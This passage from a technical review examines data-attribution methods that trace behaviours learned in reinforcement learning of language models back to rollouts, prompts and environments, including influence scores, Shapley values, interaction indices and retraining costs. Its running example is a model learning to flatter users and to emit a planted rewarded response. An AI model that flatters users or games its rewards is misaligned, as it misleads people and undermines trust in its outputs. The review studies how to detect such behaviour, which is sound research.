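An accurate method should find the rollouts that earned the bonus. In a similar earlier setup, removing such rollouts and retraining lowered the rate of the behavior by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three seeds. Removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect.

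Nautiyal compared scores that use a target, such as TracIn and a version of TRAK, with a control that ranks training steps by the size of their gradient and ignores the behavior altogether. The main results for the three seeds were:

| Result | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in which the final model showed the behavior | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| **Ranking by training step: share of top-ranked rollouts that earned the bonus** | | | |
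| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| Similarity to the target gradient | 40.4% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
| Gradient size only | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| **Ranking within a group: probability that a rollout with the behavior ranks above one without it** | | | |
| Similarity to the target gradient | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Gradient size only | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

The targeted scores found more than four times as many bonus rollouts as chance, but the control, which used only gradient size, did about as well. On two seeds, it matched or beat every targeted method. Group normalization explains this result, because a bonus that goes to only some attempts makes the rewards in a group vary, so the steps with bonuses tend to have large gradients.

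When Nautiyal looked only at early steps with a nonzero gradient, no method did much better than chance. None could have, because the test recorded only one gradient per step, shared by all the rollouts in that step. A developer who saves only one gradient per step can tell when the model was learning, but not which rollouts it was learning from.

Nautiyal therefore also calculated a separate gradient for each rollout and compared rollouts from the same group. In the last two rows of the table, guessing would score 0.5. Similarity to the target was no better than guessing on seed 0, and gradient size was no better than guessing on seed 1. With a new set of rollouts from the same seed 1 model, the similarity score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which was no longer distinguishable from chance.

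These per-rollout figures include a correction for fluency. At the time of this test, 82 to 93 percent of the rollouts showed the behavior, so a rollout without it was improbable under the model. Ranking rollouts by their probability under the model identified the behavior at least as well as any gradient method did before the correction.

The per-rollout test used new rollouts that Nautiyal generated from a saved checkpoint, because the training logs didn't contain the original text. It measures whether a score finds rollouts that contain the behavior, not whether those rollouts caused it. An influence score could therefore fail this test and still predict the results of retraining, although the experiment gives no evidence that these scores would.

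In all three seeds, Nautiyal found that the gradient of only the few tokens that make up the planted response partly aligned with a target taken from real replies containing that response. The cosine similarities were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means no relation. When the target instead came from an artificial reply that began with the planted response, the similarities were −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11. The behavior is therefore detectable in the gradient, but the rest of a long reply can obscure it, and so can using a target from the wrong context.

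Scoring individual tokens or passages may therefore work better than scoring whole rollouts. The planted response is an easy case, though, because it is always the same token, whereas flattery can take many forms and may be spread over an entire reply.

The first row of the table also shows why it is hard to estimate Shapley values by retraining. Three runs with identical settings produced the behavior in 100, 40 and 70 percent of tests, a standard deviation of 30 points. Testing each model only 20 times would account for a standard deviation of about 10 points. If other behaviors were equally unstable, measuring a single marginal contribution to within a standard error of 5 points would take about 70 pairs of runs.

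### Choosing rollouts and prompts

Most work on attribution in reinforcement learning aims to train a better model with less computation, and its results are more encouraging. Liu and colleagues used RL-IF to filter data over windows of up to five rounds. Their method trains normally through a window, removes the most harmful samples, returns to the window's starting weights and trains again on the remaining samples. Across six control and navigation tasks, it needed 43 percent fewer rollouts on average than standard PPO to reach the same performance. On GPT-Neo, it took less than a third of the time to reach the lowest toxicity that standard training achieved.

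In *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) filter rollouts while training language models to reason. Their method, I-PPO, scores each rollout by comparing its gradient with the average gradient on a validation set of human-written solutions. It discards rollouts with negative scores and weights the rest in proportion to their scores. Shu and colleagues applied it to five models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics, physics and social-reasoning questions.

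I-PPO was significantly better than supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and standard PPO in 36 of 45 comparisons. LLaMA-3-8B answered 68 percent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K correctly when trained with I-PPO, compared with 56 percent with PPO. Discarding a random half of the rollouts did worse than I-PPO. However, the reported standard errors come from running each trained model five times, so the significance tests apparently leave out variation between training runs.

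The scores also seem to partly reflect the quality of the reasoning. Among rollouts with correct answers, GPT-4o more often labeled those with negative scores as containing flawed or nonsensical steps. Its labels matched human judgments in 93 of 100 checked cases.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, choose which prompts to train on, rather than which rollouts. They study training with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether the final answer is correct. Scoring a prompt normally requires new rollouts from the current model, and in their setup generating a batch of rollouts took about nine times as long as computing its gradient. They avoid this by reusing rollouts that the starting model generated before training. To estimate the current model's gradient, they reweight each token by how much more or less likely the current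 model is to write it than the starting model was.

Their method, CROPI, scores each prompt by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the gradient on a small validation set. This removes the influence of gradient size, which Nautiyal found so misleading. Every 100 or 200 steps, CROPI scores the entire training set again and chooses the best 10 percent for the next phase. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on two mathematics benchmarks after 1,000 steps:

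| Training problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 64.2% |
| All problems | 69.4% |
| Random 10%, chosen again at each phase | 68.0% |
| 10% solved about half the time by the starting model, chosen once | 69.1% |
| 10% by influence, chosen once | 68.7% |
| 10% by influence, chosen again at each phase (CROPI) | 70.3% |

Training on all the problems took 2.66 times as many steps as CROPI, and about 2.2 times as long when CROPI's selection time is included. CROPI's final accuracy was about 1 percentage point higher for this model and for the two others that Zhu and colleagues tested, one of which has 7 billion parameters.

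Much of the gain seems to come from choosing problems again at each phase. When problems were chosen only once, selecting them by influence did slightly worse than picking problems that the model solves about half the time. None of the baselines re-ranked the whole training set by difficulty at each phase, so it isn't clear how much of CROPI's gain comes from influence scores. Because CROPI reuses the starting model's attempts, any problem that model always failed keeps a gradient of zero, and CROPI can't recognize when the problem becomes useful later in training.

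### Why better training doesn't prove that the scores are right

As with removal tests on fixed data, a filter can help even when most of its scores are wrong. Suppose a score has a correlation of only 0.2 with each sample's true effect, and a developer removes the lowest-scoring 10 percent. If the scores and true effects are both normally distributed, the mean effect of the removed samples is about a third of a standard deviation below the overall average, so removing them helps. But more than a third of them are better than average, and the same scores would be almost useless for deciding how much any one sample contributed.

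Zhu and colleagues compared gradients estimated from old attempts with gradients from new ones on 50 problems. For 40 of them, the two gradients pointed in broadly similar directions, with a cosine similarity above 0.6. But when they used each set of gradients to find the problems most similar to a given one, the top 10 percent agreed only 28.8 percent of the time, although CROPI still trained the model faster.

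The gain can also come from something other than attribution. I-PPO's validation set contains human-written solutions, which standard PPO doesn't use during reinforcement learning, so the scores may work by favoring rollouts that resemble those solutions. CROPI may partly work by finding problems like those in the benchmark. When the validation examples came from GSM8K, 99 of the 100 highest-ranked problems in the final phase came from the GSM8K training set. A comparison with random selection can rule out that the gain comes from using less data alone, but it can't rule out these explanations.

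The size of the gain also depends on other choices. Hu and colleagues reported that their filter cut GPT-Neo's training time to about a quarter when it removed about half of the data. Liu and colleagues ran the same filter on the same model and task but removed only 10 percent, and training was only slightly faster than standard training. Because the gain can vary this much for one scoring method, it is weak evidence of how accurate the scores are.

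### Shapley values from retraining

In *Action Shapley*, Ghosh and Dutta (2026) apply retraining-based Shapley values to reinforcement learning in small systems without language models. They train a simulator of a computer system on recorded data and then train a control agent inside the simulator. Each player is a 24-hour recording of the system in one configuration, and the utility is the agent's total reward. The five tasks range from choosing the size of a virtual machine to cooling a data center, and each has between 5 and 15 players.

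The algorithm starts with large sets of players and works down until it reaches a set too small or too poor to produce a successful agent. The values therefore leave out contributions to smaller sets, which can matter a great deal when players work only in combination. Some players get no value at all, as in the virtual-machine task, where three of the five players were indispensable to the agent's success.

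Ghosh and Dutta say that stopping early saves more than 80 percent of the computation, but their formula doesn't seem to match the algorithm. In the task with 15 players, the algorithm stopped at sets of five, and the formula gives a saving of 99.9 percent. But sets of five or more players make up 94 percent of all 32,768 subsets, so working down to that size would save only about 6 percent.

The values were almost identical for two different reinforcement-learning algorithms, except for one recording with a value of −0.7 under one algorithm and 0.68 under the other. That difference may be due to a misprint. The agreement is encouraging, but both algorithms used the same type of simulator and the same small set of recordings.

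None of the six studies, including Ghosh and Dutta's, reports Shapley values for the reinforcement learning of a language model, whether from retraining or within a single run. Hu and colleagues came closest with their one-round scores for GPT-Neo, but these cover only the immediate effect of each reply.

Attribution is difficult partly because rollouts are hard to treat as players in a Shapley calculation. Each rollout depends on earlier ones, so a developer can't assume that a model trained on an arbitrary subset of rollouts would have produced them. Recordings and environments don't have this problem, because the developer can include them or leave them out before training begins.

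## Valuing whole environments when their effects combine

Valuing whole environments also involves far fewer players than valuing rollouts. A run with 300 environments, 1,000 tasks per environment and 16 attempts per task produces 4.8 million rollouts but has only 300 environments to value.

With few players, a developer can also investigate an odd value. Ghorbani and Zou did this with their 22 health centers from the UK Biobank, a medical database. They suggest that Nottingham's value for colon cancer was negative because age is a poor predictor there. Across all centers, people who developed the disease were clearly older (p = 0.0000015), but in Nottingham the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.14). This explanation is tentative because the colon-cancer data covered 3,180 people, or about 145 per center, and a sample that small can easily miss a real difference.

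### An environment and the sum of its parts

An environment's Shapley value when it is treated as one player can differ from the sum of its tasks' Shapley values. The two are equal if the utility is additive or if tasks interact only in pairs. With pairwise interactions, both methods credit the joint effect of two tasks in the same environment entirely to that environment, and split the joint effect of two tasks in different environments equally between those environments.

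The two can differ once an effect involves three or more players. Suppose the developer divides environment A from the flattery example into two halves, which together have the same effect as before. C still gets 10 points, and the other values depend on how the halves combine with B:

| How A works with B | Each half of A | A in total | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is a single player | – | 15 | 15 |
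| Each half adds 15 points if B is present | 7.5 | 15 | 15 |
| Either half is enough for all 30 points | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| The behavior needs both halves | 10 | 20 | 10 |

The difference can be extreme when the players are single tasks. Suppose A has 1,000 tasks, B has 100, and any one task from A plus any one from B is enough to produce the 30 points. The task values then add up to 2.7 for A and 27.3 for B. Both environments are equally necessary, but B's tasks get more of the credit because there are fewer of them. For a developer who wants to know which environments caused a behavior, valuing whole environments is more useful, and gives 15 points to each.

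### Splitting and copying

*Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues for adding up the values of the parts, because sellers can exploit the method that treats each group of data as a single player. Suppose two sellers each have enough data for a model to reach 60 percent accuracy, and having both datasets adds nothing. Each seller's value is 30. If one seller divides its data between two companies, and each half is still enough to reach 60 percent, the three players get 20 each and that seller collects 40.

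Lee and colleagues call this a shell company attack. They prove that for data drawn at random from one source, splitting a dataset raises its expected total value whenever

$$\bar v(s+3)-3\bar v(s+2)+3\bar v(s+1)-\bar v(s)>0$$

where v̄(s) is the average utility of s examples. This holds for many learning curves that rise quickly and then level off. Their remedy is to treat every example as a player and give each group the sum of its members' values. They prove that this is the only rule that satisfies group versions of the four Shapley axioms and a fifth axiom, that a group's value must not depend on how the other data is divided.

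They tested both rules on the image generator Stable Diffusion, which they fine-tuned on 30 logos from each of four brands. When each group counted as one player, splitting Google's logos into two groups and Sprite's into two groups raised both brands' shares. For images of the Vodafone logo, Google and Sprite got larger shares than Vodafone. The summed values stayed stable, but that follows from their definition and doesn't show that the resulting shares are right.

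Summing also gives more credit to sellers with more data. If the interchangeable sellers have 1,000 and 100 examples, they get 54.5 and 5.5 points, so a seller can gain by copying its own data. Lee and colleagues describe copying as an open problem. Their algorithm estimates a group's total without valuing each member, but it still samples training sets of every size, so 300,000 tasks would require at least 300,000 retrainings.

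Copying a whole environment can raise or lower its owner's total. If an exact copy of A adds nothing new, A and its copy get 5 points each and B gets 20, as in the case where either half is enough. The total for A's owner falls from 15 points to 10 because the copy makes B scarcer than A. A copy of C would leave its owner's total at 10, and a copy of one of the two interchangeable datasets would raise its owner's total from 30 to 40. A copy may also change the training itself, because it doubles the environment's share of the tasks unless the developer adjusts for it.

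How data is divided into datasets matters less when there are many datasets and each has a small effect. Tamine and colleagues prove that if the utility depends smoothly on the pooled data, a dataset's Shapley value approaches the product of its size, a measure of how its content shifts the utility, and a factor that is the same for every dataset. If a dataset were split randomly in half, each half would then get about half its value. But a pair like A and B can't occur with such a utility, because no single dataset can change the utility much once the pool is large.

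A developer who owns all the environments doesn't have to worry about sellers gaming the values. It is still sensible to fix the boundaries between environments before seeing any results, for example by grouping tasks that share a grader.

### The pairwise interaction index

The values would also be 15, 15 and 10 if the utility were additive and A and B each added 15 points, so the developer can't tell from them that A and B do nothing alone. To tell the two cases apart, the developer needs a separate number for the pair.

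Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *KernelSHAP-IQ*, use the Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced in 1999. For two players i and j it is

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{(n-2-|T|)!\,|T|!}{(n-1)!}\left[v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T)\right]$$

The term in brackets is the effect of adding both players to a set T, minus the effects of adding each one separately. The weights average this over all sets of the other players, giving each set size the same total weight.

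For A and B, the only other player is C, which can be absent or present. Without C, the bracket is 30 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 30. With C, it is 40 − 10 − 10 + 10 = 30. Each case has a weight of one half, so the index is 30. The index for A and C is zero. A negative index means that two players are partly redundant. For example, C and an exact copy of it would have an index of −10.

*Faith-Shap* (2022) points out that the index doesn't satisfy efficiency. Adding the pair's 30 to the three Shapley values gives 70 instead of 40. A common correction subtracts half of each player's interactions from its Shapley value. This leaves 0 for A, 0 for B, 10 for C and 30 for the pair, which add up to 40 and describe the example exactly.

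The corrected values are harder to interpret when three environments have an effect only together. If A, B and a fourth environment, D, produced 40 points only as a trio, each pair would have an index of 20 and each environment would have a corrected value of −6.7. The indices and corrected values still add up to 40, but a developer might wrongly conclude that each environment reduces flattery by itself.

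### Interactions between real training domains

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) gives some idea of how much reinforcement-learning domains interact. It trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on five domains separately and then on all five together. The table shows the gains in percentage points over the model before reinforcement learning:

| Training domain | Tool use (BFCL v3) | Mathematics (AIME 2024) |
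|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.3 | 21.6 |
| Coding | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| Science | −0.5 | 8.7 |
| Instruction following | 0.5 | 11.8 |
| Agent tasks | 9.1 | 1.6 |
| Sum of the separate gains | 10.0 | 49.2 |
| All five together | 10.7 | 25.2 |

On tool use, the paper concludes that the other domains become helpful once the model also trains on agent tasks. But the joint gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains by only 0.7 points, which run-to-run noise could easily produce. The makeup of the mixed data supports the conclusion better. Only about 12 percent of it was agent tasks, so if the joint run drew tasks in that proportion, it beat the agent-only run with less than a third as much training on them. However, the agent-only run may have stopped improving early, in which case its extra training made little difference.

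The mathematics results show a much larger interaction in the other direction. Adding the separate gains to the starting score of 56 percent would give 105 percent, so the domains must overlap. Part of the shortfall could come from run length, since the joint run had 1,000 steps and each separate run had 400.

In other experiments too, mathematics scores rose with almost any training. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained a similar model on logic puzzles alone, and its mathematics score rose by 24 points, nearly as much as the 26 points from training on mathematics problems. Logic scores rose by 77 points with logic training but by at most 13 with training on any other domain. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports a similar difference between domains and suggests that training on other domains brings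 out abilities the model already has from pretraining. Environments that draw on such abilities may therefore often be redundant with one another.

### Searching 44,850 pairs

Three hundred environments form 300 × 299/2 = 44,850 pairs. To measure each pair's joint effect on the starting model, a developer would need one run for each environment and one for each pair, 45,150 in total. Even these runs would miss interactions that depend on what else is in the training set.

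Random subsets are more efficient, because every run provides information about every pair. With T runs on random halves of the environments, the developer compares, for each pair, the mean scores of runs with both environments, only the first, only the second and neither. If scores vary between runs with standard deviation s, the estimated interaction has a standard error of 4s/√T. That is twice the standard error of a single environment's Banzhaf value, so equal precision takes four times as many runs.

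If s is 10 points and the developer trains 2,000 models, the standard error is 0.9 points. Among 44,850 pairs with no interaction, the largest estimate would typically be about 4 points by chance. A 30-point interaction would be obvious, but a 2-point interaction could not be told apart from the many chance estimates of that size. With a few thousand runs, the developer could therefore find the pairs that interact most strongly, but could not accurately estimate the interaction of every pair.

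In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) look for the strongest interactions, including those among more than two players, by fitting decision trees to the scores of random subsets. They tested the method with 2 to 8 times n log₂ n evaluations for n players, which would be about 4,900 to 19,700 runs for 300 environments. In most of their experiments, the players were words or other parts of an input, so each evaluation required one run of a trained model. They also applied the method to image classifiers retrained on subsets of CIFAR-10, where it identified near-duplicate images as redundant and found images of different classes that worked together.

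The trees work best when the members of an important group also matter in smaller groups or alone. A and B meet this condition, because each raises the average flattery rate over random subsets by 15 points. Because of this, the developer could also estimate single values first and then test only the 190 pairs among the 20 highest-valued environments. This shortcut would miss two environments that each raise flattery by 30 points alone but have no effect when both are present, because their average effects would be zero. Butler and colleagues warn that the trees also do worse on interactions of this kind.

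### What step-wise gradient values do with a pair

In-run values divide the credit for each update separately, so how much credit A and B each get depends on when the model trains on them. To see why, let a and b measure how far training on A and on B has progressed, from 0 to 1, and let the pair's contribution to the flattery rate be 30ab. A small step on A then changes the rate by 30b times the change in a.

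If the run trains on A first, b stays at 0 while a rises, so A gets no credit. B then gets all 30 points because a is already 1. In the opposite order, A gets all 30. If every batch mixes the two equally, a and b rise together and each environment gets 15, which is its Shapley value. But if A progresses twice as fast, finishing when B is halfway, A gets 7.5 and B gets 22.5.

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* proves that first-order values are additive within an update. The second-order formula adds only the interactions between examples in the same batch. In a run of 1,000 evenly mixed updates, the first-order credits total 29.97 points and the second-order term contributes the remaining 0.03. If A and B never appear in the same batch, the second-order term contributes nothing. Nearly all of the interaction happens between updates, because one environment changes the model that the other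 then trains.

The derivation assumes that training on B works equally well without A, which may be false in reinforcement learning. If the model needs a skill from A to succeed at B's tasks, every attempt at B before training on A fails. The advantages are all zero, so the model learns nothing from B until it has trained on A.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One Step, One Lead*, found evidence that comparing gradients within one step misses such effects. They measured how much an update on one domain damaged performance on another. The alignment of the two domains' gradients at the same point had correlations of −0.19 and −0.22 with the damage, depending on how they measured it. How far one update undid the previous update's changes to token probabilities had a correlation of 0.40 with the damage, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.69, so the relationship could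 be weak.

The order of training can also change the final model. Yang and colleagues trained twelve models, each on a different sequence of three domains that included mathematics and science. The six that trained on mathematics before science scored 36 to 39 percent on science questions, while the six that trained on science before mathematics scored 26 to 32 percent. *CARE-RL* (2026) reports a smaller loss of the same kind, in which later stages undid about a fifth of an earlier gain in instruction following.

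These training orders are separate from the orders in the Shapley formula, which only determine which sets the developer compares. If a developer trains on environments in sequence, v(S) has no definite value until the developer fixes a rule for ordering them. The simplest rule is to mix all the environments in every batch, which also makes step-wise values less arbitrary.

Influence functions can include some interactions between updates. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a curvature term to the usual sum of individual influences:

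$$\Delta f\approx\frac{1}{N}\nabla f^{\top}u_S+\frac{1}{2N^2}u_S^{\top}H_f\,u_S$$

Here f is the measured outcome, N is the number of training examples, H_f is the curvature of f, and u_S is the sum of the estimated shifts in the weights from removing each example in the group S. In the flattery example, the first term predicts that removing A and B will lower the rate by 60 points. The second adds back 30, which gives the correct drop of 30 points. If players interact only in pairs, a player's Shapley value is its leave-one-out value minus half of its interactions, here 30 − 15 = 15.

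On six combinations of small models and datasets, the new term raised the rank correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining by as much as 0.67. Heo and colleagues deliberately chose groups of similar examples, which the usual sum tends to estimate poorly. They also used the method to select instruction data for Llama-3.1-8B. The model's average score on seven tasks was 66.9, compared with 57.3 using the usual sum and 63.0 using random selection. The formula still adds up the examples' separate shifts in the weights, so it remains inaccurate when a developer removes a large share of the data, which limits its use for whole environments.

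### How the choice of utility changes the values

Some interactions come from the scale of measurement. Suppose that each of four environments raises the log-odds of flattery by 3, whichever others are present. (The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of flattery divided by the probability of no flattery.) The utility is then additive in log-odds, but the rate behaves quite differently:

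| Environments included | Log-odds | Flattery rate | Added by the last environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | – |
| 1 | −3 | 4.7% | 4.5 points |
| 2 | 0 | 50.0% | 45.3 points |
| 3 | 3 | 95.3% | 45.3 points |
| 4 | 6 | 99.8% | 4.5 points |

Any two environments seem to reinforce each other when added to the starting model, because their joint effect is 41 points larger than the sum of their separate effects. When the same two are added to a model already trained on the other two, they seem redundant, because their joint effect is 41 points smaller than the sum. Benchmark scores can have the same problem near 0 or 100 percent, which may explain part of the overlap on AIME.

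A pass mark can create interactions even for an environment with a constant effect. In the three-environment example, suppose the utility is 1 when the flattery rate exceeds 35 percent and 0 otherwise. Only the full set passes, so A, B and C each get a value of one third, and every pair has an interaction index of one half. C appears to depend on A and B, although it adds 10 percentage points to the flattery rate of every set. With a pass mark of 20 percent, C's value is zero.

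Log-probabilities avoid hard thresholds and can reveal a change while the behavior is still too rare to observe. A model that flatters users in 0.2 percent of conversations would probably not do so in any of 100 test conversations. But developers usually score fixed replies, which can become more likely even if the model doesn't flatter users more often in its own words.

A developer who finds a large interaction in the rate can therefore repeat the calculation in log-odds, using the same trained models. If the interaction disappears, it came from the choice of scale. Rescaling can't remove the interaction if A and B have an effect together but neither has one alone, because an additive utility would predict no effect from the pair on any scale. To identify such a case, the developer would need enough test conversations to distinguish a rate that stays at zero from one that rises slightly.

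The flattery rate is the better utility for explaining how much flattery users encounter. Log-odds are better for comparing how strongly each environment pushes the model toward flattery, because the comparison depends less on how close the rate already is to 0 or 100 percent.

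## What it would cost to value hundreds of environments

The compute needed to value environments by retraining depends on how many environments there are and how much compute each run takes. Developers of open models publish some of these figures, but most of the figures available for closed frontier models are outside estimates.

### How many environments a model trains on

The number of environments depends heavily on what counts as one. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI and describe the boundary between an environment and a task as fuzzy. A copy of a spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains a single bug to fix. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) treats the environment as one part of a task, alongside the problem and the grader.

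Developers who use broad categories report few environments. *INTELLECT-3*, by Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, describes seven for training a 106-billion-parameter model, but one of them contains 29 kinds of logic puzzle. Counting each kind separately would give 35. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists 21 environments.

Other runs used hundreds of environments. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 147. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) built 400 small ones, each a program that generates problems of one type, such as sorting a list. *TRON* (2026) has 520 for visual reasoning.

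When environments are defined narrowly, their number reaches the thousands. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports 1,827 synthetic environments with 4,417 tasks, about 2.4 tasks each, and another 24,667 coding tasks from real software projects. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports about 30,000 prompts with working execution environments.

Industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) say in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI bought hundreds of replica websites, at about $20,000 each, to train its ChatGPT Agent. This is the analysts' claim, not a disclosure by OpenAI.

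Three hundred players is therefore realistic, but the developer has some freedom to choose fewer. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained on 128 software-engineering environments from only 11 code repositories. A developer could treat each repository as a player, instead of each environment.

### What one run costs

The largest disclosed reinforcement learning runs used around 100,000 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used that much to train an 8-billion-parameter model. They note that DeepSeek used the same number of GPU-hours to train R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, and that this was 3.75 percent of the model's pretraining compute.

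Senghaas and colleagues used 480 GPUs for reinforcement learning, and each step took about 1,500 seconds. Their training curves run to about 600 steps, which comes to about 120,000 GPU-hours. *DeepSeek-V3.2* says only that reinforcement learning used more than 10 percent as much compute as pretraining. If pretraining took about as much compute as it did for R1-Zero, that is at least 270,000 GPU-hours.

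| Reinforcement-learning run | GPU-hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | More than 20,000 (H100) | Disclosed |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50,000 (GB200) | Disclosed |
| Khatri and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model | 100,000 (GB200) | Disclosed |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 (H800) | Disclosed |
| INTELLECT-3 | About 120,000 (H200) | Calculated from step time |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | At least 270,000 (H800) | Estimated from pretraining cost |

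The hours aren't strictly comparable, because a GB200 does considerably more work in an hour than an H800.

Frontier runs may be far larger. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds environments, that reinforcement learning uses about $2,400 of compute per task. At that rate, a run with 30,509 tasks, as many as Avalon-M1 used, would cost $73 million. That is 37 million GPU-hours at $2 each, the rental price assumed in *DeepSeek-V3.2*. This estimate is too rough to plan with, but it suggests that 100,000 GPU-hours is low for a frontier developer. The budget below still uses 100,000 because that figure is based on disclosed runs and is easy to scale up.

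### A budget for 300 environments

Suppose that training on 300 environments raises a model's score by 30 points, and that each environment adds 0.1 points regardless of which others are included. Scores from repeated runs on the same data have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the developer wants to estimate each environment's value with a standard error of 0.05 points. Because the utility is additive, each environment's Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out values are all 0.1 points.

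| Method | Calculation | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 200 orderings: 2 × 0.5²/200 = 0.05² | 60,000 |
| Repeated leave-one-out | 100 runs without each environment: 0.5²/100 = 0.05² | 30,000 |
| Mean score with minus mean score without | 4 × (0.5² + 0.75)/1,600 = 0.05² | 1,600 |
| Regression on random halves | 4 × 0.5²/(700 − 300) = 0.05² | 700 |
| In-run values | No retraining | 1 |

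The leave-one-out figure assumes that the developer already knows the full set's average score. Measuring that score too would take about 10% more runs.

The 0.75 in the third row is the variance from the other 299 environments, each of which is in a run with probability one half. Regression removes this variance by accounting for which environments were present, but estimating 300 coefficients uses up about 300 runs. The developer can avoid most of that loss by choosing the subsets instead of drawing them at random. In a balanced design, each environment is in half of the runs and each pair appears together in a quarter of them. The effects of the other environments then cancel exactly, and 400 runs are enough.

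In-run values need only the original run, but the 0.05 target doesn't apply to them. They describe only that run, and a run with another seed could give different values.

A standard error of 0.05 is still fairly coarse. About seven of the 300 environments would get a negative estimate by chance, even though all of them help equally in this example. A formal guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality takes far more runs. If contributions lie between 0 and 30 points, keeping every error below 1.5 points with at least 95 percent probability takes about 1,880 orderings, or 564,000 runs. That error is 5 percent of the range, but fifteen times the average value.

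### How realistic the assumptions are

The assumed gain of 30 points is high for an average over many benchmarks. Zarov and colleagues raised their model's average on 16 benchmarks from 46.3 to 51.8 percent, a gain of 0.04 points per environment. On one research benchmark the gain was 20 points, or 0.14 per environment. Zeng and colleagues gained 3.37 points from 400 environments, less than 0.01 each, although their model had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. If the total gain were 3 points instead of 30, regression on random halves would need 40,300 runs to reach the same relative precision.

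The assumed noise may also be too low. Khatri and colleagues repeated one training recipe three times and put the error margin for the estimated final pass rate at 2 percentage points. That margin isn't a standard deviation, but even a standard deviation of 1 point would raise the number of runs needed to 1,900 for the regression and 240,000 for permutation sampling. The test also has to be large. With 2,500 test problems, the number Zeng and colleagues used in their main comparisons, chance alone can contribute a standard deviation of up to 1 point. Reducing that to 0.5 points could take 10,000 attempts per model.

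The least realistic assumption is additivity. He and colleagues varied the number of environments while keeping the amount of training nearly constant. They measured loss as the negative logarithm of the success rate, and found that in mathematics and coding it fell according to

$$L=L_\infty+K\,D^{-0.41}$$

where D is the number of environments and L∞ is the loss that remains however many there are. By this curve, the 256th environment lowers the loss only about an eighth as much as the 9th to 256th do on average. Leave-one-out would therefore give each environment about an eighth of that average. Detecting an effect that small with the same relative precision takes 64 times as many runs.

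Regression on random halves would also give values too low, at about a third of the average, because it measures what an environment adds to 128 others. The weighted regression for Shapley values avoids this problem but needs more runs. If the developer draws every set size equally often and weights each run on s environments in proportion to 1/(s(300 − s)), bringing the run-to-run noise alone down to the target takes about 1,250 runs.

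The developer also has to decide whether to give an omitted environment's training time to the others or shorten the run. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026), like He and colleagues, keeps the total amount of training fixed. A useless environment then has a negative value because it takes time away from useful ones. Shortening the run would halve the compute needed to train on half the environments, but it would mix the effect of the data with the effect of longer training.

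Automatic schedules complicate this further. Zarov and colleagues used a system that trained more on environments where scores were changing, and they added many of the open-source environments partway through. A developer retraining on subsets needs to apply the same rule for the schedule and start dates to every subset.

### From runs to GPU-hours

The table converts the counts into GPU-hours for full runs, branches, and small runs. A branch starts from a shared checkpoint and continues for 5 percent of the usual training. A small run uses 1 percent of a full run's compute, for example by training a smaller model.

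| Method | Full run (100,000 each) | Branch (5,000 each) | Small run (1,000 each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 6 billion | 300 million | 60 million |
| Repeated leave-one-out | 3 billion | 150 million | 30 million |
| Mean with minus mean without | 160 million | 8 million | 1.6 million |
| Regression on random halves | 70 million | 3.5 million | 700,000 |
| In-run values | 100,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |

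At $2 per GPU-hour, permutation sampling with full runs would cost $12 billion. Barber and Denain put OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute for 2026 at around $19 billion. Regression would cost $140 million, 23 times the $6 million price of 300 replica websites at $20,000 each. A large developer could pay that but would probably rather spend the money on training.

Computing in-run values adds some work to the original run, but generating rollouts usually takes more compute than updating the weights. Senghaas and colleagues used 16 machines for training and 44 for generating rollouts. If scoring the rollouts doubled the work of the training machines, the whole run would take about 27 percent more compute. The 8 percent overhead measured on GPT-2 would add about 2 percent, but that experiment used texts much shorter than these rollouts, which could reach 65,536 tokens.

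### What the cheaper runs assume

Small runs can take far fewer than 1,000 GPU-hours. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports about 20 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning on a 4-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 700 runs would take 14,000 GPU-hours, about a seventh of the compute for one full run.

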